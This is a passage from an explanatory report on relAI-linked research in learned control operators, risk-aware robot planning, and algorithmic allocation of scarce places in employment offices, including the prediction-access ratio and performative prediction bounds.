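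From recorded states, commands and rates of change, their method learns the system's infinitesimal generator G. This is the continuous-time relative of the Koopman operator and describes how fast any quantity is changing on average. The task comes in only afterwards, as a reward r for each state and command. For a fixed way of choosing commands, the value V of a state is the total reward to expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. It satisfies

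ρV = r + GV

where ρ is the rate at which later rewards lose weight. The equation resembles one for an investment, where the required return equals the current payout plus the expected change in price. It is linear in V, and a new task changes r but not the learned model of motion.

Finding the best commands is harder because changing the commands also changes the motion. The researchers assume that commands enter the equations of motion linearly and that the penalty for using them is suitably convex, such as the square of the motor force. Each state then has a single best command, often given by an explicit formula.

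Hoischen and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between the calculated values and the best achievable ones if the learned generator is accurate enough. The limit has separate parts for errors in learning, stopping the calculation early and calculating in finite time steps. However, it applies to an average over the kinds of states in the recordings, so it guarantees little for a robot that enters states the recordings rarely cover. They illustrate the method by swinging up a simulated pendulum and call their results proof-of-concept.

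### Bad outcomes and forbidden paths

Risk-aware optimisation accounts for rare bad outcomes that an average can hide. Suppose a robot can carry a tray along two routes. Route A always takes 10 seconds. Route B takes 8 seconds on 95 trips out of 100 and 40 seconds on the other five, when the robot gets stuck. B is faster on average, at 9.6 seconds, but its slowest ten trips average 24 seconds, compared with 10 on A. A planner that minimises the average of the slowest tenth therefore picks A. This measure is called conditional value-at-risk, and *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), which is not relAI work, applies it to four-legged robots. As the share of trips included shrinks from all of them to only the very slowest, the measure moves from the ordinary mean towards the worst case. The standard measure does not extend naturally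 to decisions in several stages, according to *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025), also from outside relAI. The slowest tenth of whole trips is not the same as the slowest tenth of what remains after the first corner, so a robot that recalculates on the way may abandon its original plan.

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to turn random noise into realistic examples in many small steps. In control, each example is a whole trajectory, and the training data are demonstrations of the task. The generated trajectories tend to respect limits that the demonstrations respected. *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (2024), which has no confirmed link to relAI, explains that they can still break these limits because the process is random and the model only approximates the true range of trajectories. Avoiding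 an obstacle that was absent from the demonstrations is harder still. A program could move each forbidden point to the nearest permitted one, but the robot may then be unable to follow the path. If the points are a tenth of a second apart, shifting one of them 20 centimetres sideways requires an extra 2 metres per second. The new path may also miss the goal. The generating process therefore has to account for both the constraints and the way the robot can move.

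For comparison, in a TUM study not funded by relAI, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) monitor the robot for failure while it is working. Their system, described in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its generated actions are also highly uncertain. They tested it in five simulated and real-world environments. Because they set both thresholds using only successful runs, they can formally guarantee a limit on false alarms but not a similar limit on missed failures.

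### What control gave back to learning theory

The operator methods already have uses beyond machines. *Sequence Modeling with Spectral Mean Flows* (2025), for which Beier had support from the DAAD programme, uses them to generate sequences such as time series, with results competitive with the best existing methods. According to the survey *Koopman operator theory* (2026), learning theory helps to analyse Koopman methods without assumptions about how the data are distributed, and Koopman models in turn have uses in diffusion models, reinforcement learning and neural network pruning.

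The chair's most direct contribution to theory explains where the errors in a learned operator come from. In *Demystifying Linear Operator Learning for Control Systems*, again with funding from the DAAD programme, Beier, Hoischen and colleagues (2026) split the total error into six parts. One part arises when the model tracks too few functions. In the example, a model could predict the next x₁ and x₂ perfectly from x₁, x₂ and x₁², but without a rule for the next x₁², it could not repeat the step in linear form. Other parts come from noisy data and from regularisation, a deliberate bias that keeps small changes in the data from causing large changes in the model. The researchers find that several popular control methods account for only some of these errors. The paper is purely theoretical and does not measure how large each part is in practice.

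It also contains a warning: "Downstream algorithms may thus fail despite a small error." A learned operator can be numerically close to the true one and still lack a property that the controller depends on. Suppose friction multiplies a vibration by 0.99 at each step, and the model has learned 1.01. The error is only 0.02, but after 300 steps the real vibration has shrunk to about 5% of its original size, while the predicted one has grown to almost 20 times its original size. Learning theorists often judge a model by its average prediction error, which would hardly distinguish 0.99 from 1.01, but in control theory it is fundamental whether the factor is below or above 1. Beier and colleagues leave for future work how to certify from data that the true system is stable.

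## Algorithmic decision-making: better predictions or more places

Unlike a robot's controller, a public office often can't act on every prediction it makes, because it has fewer places than people who need one. An employment office might want to give extra support to the newly unemployed people most likely to be out of work for a long time, but have only enough advisers to see a fifth of all newcomers. It could spend more on better predictions or on more advisers.

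In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) find that adding places usually helps more than improving predictions, unless the predictions are almost worthless or almost perfect. The paper won one of six Outstanding Paper Awards at ICML that year (Munich Center for Machine Learning [MCML], 2025).

Unai Fischer-Abaigar was a doctoral student at LMU at the time. He writes on his web page that relAI and MCML have supported his doctorate since October 2022, and that Christoph Kern and Frauke Kreuter advise him. Kern is a relAI fellow and Kreuter sits on the school's steering committee. The paper's acknowledgements list the Volkswagen Foundation and the DAAD programme behind relAI. Juan Carlos Perdomo was one of Fischer-Abaigar's hosts at Harvard in autumn 2024, so the paper is evidently the prize-winning joint publication that he credits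 to a relAI researcher's visit.

### The prediction-access ratio

The model uses only three numbers. The office wants to find the worst-off share β of the population, and it can screen a share α, which means a caseworker looks at them more closely. R² measures the quality of the office's predictions as the share of the variation in outcomes that they explain. At an R² of 0 the predictions are no better than a lottery, and at 1 they are perfect.

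The office ranks everyone by predicted outcome and screens from the bottom up until its places run out. The system's value V is the share of the worst-off people it screens. In this model, screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm beyond using up a place.

To calculate V, the researchers assume that outcomes and prediction errors both follow bell curves and that the errors are unrelated to the predictions. Then

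V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a cut-off on the standard bell curve. Φ₂ is the probability that two bell-curve variables with correlation √R² both fall below their cut-offs. Here, that means a person is both badly off and near the bottom of the office's ranking.

The prediction-access ratio, which Perdomo introduced in 2024 for a related problem, compares a small step in each direction:

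PAR = (gain in V from raising α by a small step) / (gain in V from raising R² by a small step)

If the steps are the same size and the ratio is 3, an extra percentage point of capacity finds three times as many people as an extra point of R². Since the two points may cost very different amounts, the office should expand capacity only if

cost of the step in capacity / cost of the step in prediction < PAR

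and improve its predictions otherwise.

As an illustration, take 100,000 jobseekers, of whom 20,000 are at risk, and an office with 20,000 places. Both α and β are then 0.2. The formula gives these results for 1,000 more places and for a rise of 0.01 in R²:

| Starting R² | At-risk people found | Extra found with 1,000 places | Extra found with 0.01 more R² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 200 | 812 | 0.25 |
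| 0.25 | about 8,700 | 310 | 114 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | about 18,900 | 414 | 1,118 | 0.37 |

In the middle row, suppose that 1,000 places cost €1 million. If raising R² by 0.01 costs €500,000, the cost ratio is 2 and the office should buy places. If it costs €250,000, the cost ratio is 4. The office can then spend the same million on raising R² by 0.04 and find about 450 more people, compared with 310 if it buys places.

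Without useful predictions, the extra 1,000 places go to random people, 200 of whom are at risk. Even a tiny R² helps a lot here because the result depends on the correlation, which is the square root of R², so an R² of 0.01 already means a correlation of 0.1. When predictions are nearly perfect, the remaining mistakes all concern people close to the cut-off, and the last bit of accuracy corrects them all. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues therefore call prediction "a first and last-mile effort". In this example, adding places helps more than improving predictions for every R² from about 0.04 to 0.98.

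Places matter most when the office has very few. If it has only 1,000 places for 20,000 people at risk, even perfect predictions can't find more than 5% of them. Moderately good predictions already fill most of those places with people at risk, so better predictions add little. In this example, with an R² of 0.25, the ratio is about 56. The researchers prove that the ratio grows without limit as capacity shrinks towards zero. They also prove that it is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, β is between 3% and 50%, and the office has no more places than people at risk.

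The number 1 has no special meaning until costs are considered, because a percentage point of capacity and a point of R² are not directly comparable. When the researchers assumed that capacity was four times as expensive, improving prediction was the better choice in more situations, but expanding capacity was still better for an office with very few places.

### German jobseekers

To test whether this holds outside the bell-curve model, the researchers used a 2% sample of German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. They selected 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015, experienced by 274,515 people. The records describe each person's background, work history and last job.

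The prediction model was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. It was trained on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, then used to predict how many days people who became unemployed in 2015 would remain so. The gap between these years imitates real use, since an office has to wait up to two years to find out how long the people in its training data stayed unemployed. CatBoost reached an R² of 0.15, which is low but typical of attempts to predict people's lives.

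Germany counts unemployment as long-term after a year, and about 15% of cases lasted that long. By screening 10% of jobseekers, an office using CatBoost would find 28% of the long-term unemployed, and by screening 25% it would find 56%. The bell-curve formula gives about 23% and 47%, which is somewhat too low here. To find three quarters of the long-term unemployed, the office would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers.

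The researchers compared the benefit of adding 10 percentage points of capacity with the benefit of raising R² by 0.1. With the actual CatBoost predictions, the ratio of the first benefit to the second was high at small capacities and stayed above 1 at larger ones, meaning that extra capacity helped more. When they replaced the predictions with a lottery, the ratio fell below 1 once the office could screen at least 10% of jobseekers. In a 2025 AIhub interview, *The value of prediction in identifying the worst-off*, Fischer-Abaigar said that adding capacity seemed to be the better option in even more situations in the real data than in the theory.

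The researchers simulated better predictions by closing the same proportion of the gap between each prediction and the true outcome, about 6% for a rise from 0.15 to 0.25. If someone was unemployed for 300 days and CatBoost had predicted 200, the improved prediction was 206. A real improvement would probably help some people much more than others. CatBoost, for instance, was better than a simple decision tree mainly at telling longer periods of unemployment apart.

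That simple tree uses at most four questions about each person and fits on one sheet of paper. The share of at-risk people it found was only 1–8% lower than with CatBoost. A caseworker can explain the tree to a jobseeker, and an office could use the savings to fund more places.

German employment offices still rely on caseworkers' judgement to decide who is at risk, so the system described here is hypothetical. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) uses the German data again, now extended to 2021, to examine which information such a system would need. Nearly all the useful signal came from a person's history with the employment agency, such as earlier unemployment and benefits. Fischer-Abaigar had moved to New York University by then, but did part of the work at LMU and again acknowledges the DAAD programme.

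### When counting people gives the wrong answer

The same study shows how much the advice depends on V, which counts everyone below the cut-off equally. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a programme that pays poor households $100 each. The organisers do not know which households are poor, so they pay interviewers $13 per household to collect information to predict this. They can spend more on interviews or on payments.

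When the researchers measured success by the number of poor households reached, paying another 1% of households helped far more than interviewing another 1%, but it also cost about eight times as much. For a typical programme that interviews 20% of households and pays 5%, the larger benefit and the higher cost cancelled out, so the budget was already well balanced between interviews and payments.

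They then switched to a standard measure from development economics, in which money counts for more the poorer the recipient is. With their settings, $100 for a household that lives on $500 a year is worth about seven times as much as $100 for one that lives on $1,000. Under this measure, better information became worth more than extra payments in much of the range they examined, and the typical programme should have moved money from payments to interviews.

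The most important limit on the 2025 result is probably that it supports adding places when an office wants to reach as many people as possible who will be out of work for more than a year. If the office gives someone facing five years without work much higher priority than someone facing thirteen months, accurate ranking becomes more valuable, and better predictions could be the better choice.

### Finding people is not the same as helping them

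V also leaves out what happens after the screening. For example, two jobseekers might compete for one place on a training course. The course would lower Anna's risk of long-term unemployment from 70% to 68%, and Ben's from 40% to 20%. An office that ranks by risk would give Anna the place, although Ben would gain ten times as much.

Kern makes a broader version of this point in LMU's *Reliable AI* (2025), an interview about *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning* (Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2025). The paper, which acknowledges the same DAAD programme, argues that a decision is an attempt to cause something, so people who build decision-making systems have to ask what would happen with and without each possible action.

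Even a plain risk score involves this question. The office wants to know how likely people are to stay unemployed if it does nothing, but its records show what happened after caseworkers had helped some of them. Suppose caseworkers have long given single parents intensive support, and most of these parents found work. A model trained on these records will rate single parents as low-risk, and an office that relies on it may withdraw the support that kept their risk low. More data of the same kind would not correct the error. Kern and colleagues point out that administrative records rarely allow anyone to reconstruct how caseworkers decided whom to help.

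Researchers can deal with this by making assumptions like those behind Melnychuk's work on treatment effects, for example that the records include every important factor. They must also assume that helping one person does not affect anyone else. This is doubtful in a labour market, because a jobseeker who has taken a course may get a job that would otherwise have gone to another applicant.

A good reply to Kern is that an office may put the worst-off first because it thinks they have the strongest claim, rather than because they would gain the most. Such an office needs to know that its help works in general, but it does not need separate estimates of the effect on Anna and on Ben. Those estimates are hard to get, and Kern and colleagues concede in their article that speculative causal claims can do harm by creating false confidence. They also accept that prediction alone can be enough when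 the decision hardly affects the predicted outcome. The 2026 study of Ethiopia and Germany also cites a result by Casacuberta and Hardt that learning to allocate places well can take less data than learning how the effect varies from person to person.

The reply shows that an office can do without individual treatment effects. But an office using a risk score trained on people who had already received help would still misjudge who is worst off. Kern's minimum demand, that developers state their causal assumptions openly, therefore seems reasonable even for a system that only ranks people by need. In the interview with LMU, he also asks for systems that report how uncertain each prediction is, so that caseworkers know when to look more closely.

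### Predictions that change their own outcomes

An office that acts on its predictions changes the data it collects afterwards. Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it forecasts. It can be self-fulfilling, as when a forecast that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money. It can also be self-negating, as when a navigation app predicts a traffic jam, drivers take other roads and the jam never forms. A good employment office also produces self-negating predictions, because it sends people with a high predicted risk of staying unemployed on courses and they then find work. Anyone who checked the forecasts afterwards would count these successes as errors.

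In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask what a model can still learn under these conditions. The paper appeared in February and was accepted at that year's ICML. Julian Rodemann, who led it, works at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken. The paper is connected to relAI through Fischer-Abaigar, who acknowledges the DAAD programme.

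Suppose the German employment agency trains a model on jobseekers in Bavaria and wants to use it nationwide. Generalisation bounds from learning theory give an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on the population than on the sample it learned from. The usual bounds assume that neither the sample nor the population changes in response to the model. Rodemann and colleagues prove bounds for cases in which one or both do.

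Their bound for a reacting sample limits the model's excess risk, the difference between its average error on the population and that of the best model of the same type. Two parts of the bound are familiar from ordinary learning theory and shrink as the sample grows. The new part has, in its simplest version, the form

constant × (1 + q + q² + … + qᵏ⁻¹) × m/n

n is the number of people in the sample, m is the largest number who change in any one round, and k is the number of rounds in which the model is updated and people react to it. q combines how strongly the data respond to the model with how strongly the updated model responds to the data. After five rounds, the sum in brackets is about 1.9 if q is 0.5, 5 if q is 1, and 31 if q is 2. A larger sample does not reduce this part unless the share of people who react also falls.

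The agency faces a trade-off, because the more jobseekers it helps in Bavaria, the less it can learn from their records about jobseekers elsewhere.

When the population reacts too, the bound has to allow for an especially unlucky case in which the sample fulfils the predictions and the population negates them. For example, drivers in San Francisco might follow a new app and make it look accurate, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite, and the developers would see only the San Francisco drivers. This seems too pessimistic for jobseekers, since a useful course should help people in both Bavaria and Hamburg. The researchers assume very little about how people react, and they acknowledge that this makes the bound looser.

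In their result on retraining, the model with the best guarantee is the original one, trained before anyone had reacted. An updated model may actually be better, but nobody can promise that it will do as well without knowing how people react. The data from later rounds are still useful because they show how many people tend to react.

If 30, 50 and 40 people out of 1,000 react in three rounds, a cautious estimate from the worst round alone puts the share of the population that will react at no more than about 6.1%, with 95% confidence. Pooling all three rounds lowers this limit to about 4.6%, which tightens the guarantee for the original model. But the pooled formula assumes the rounds are independent, so its limit may be too low if the same people react every time.

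Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their bounds with German labour records from 1975 to 2017. Among 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in their records within 14 days. These changes are only a stand-in for real reactions to predictions, because the records contain no predictions that anyone could have reacted to. With 95% confidence, the model's error on the population would then exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3. That margin is wide, since guessing 50% for everyone gives an error of about 0.69 on the same scale. Nearly all of the margin comes from the 3% of the sample whose records changed.

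In a second, partly simulated test, the researchers assigned between 1% and 50% of 41,585 jobseekers to an imaginary course that always led to a job. The guarantee weakened as the share on the course grew. This complicates the advice to expand capacity, because an office that helps many more people will find it harder to tell who would have needed the help. It could preserve some of this knowledge by giving out a few places at random, but Kern and colleagues note that random assignment is often impractical or unethical when the stakes are high.
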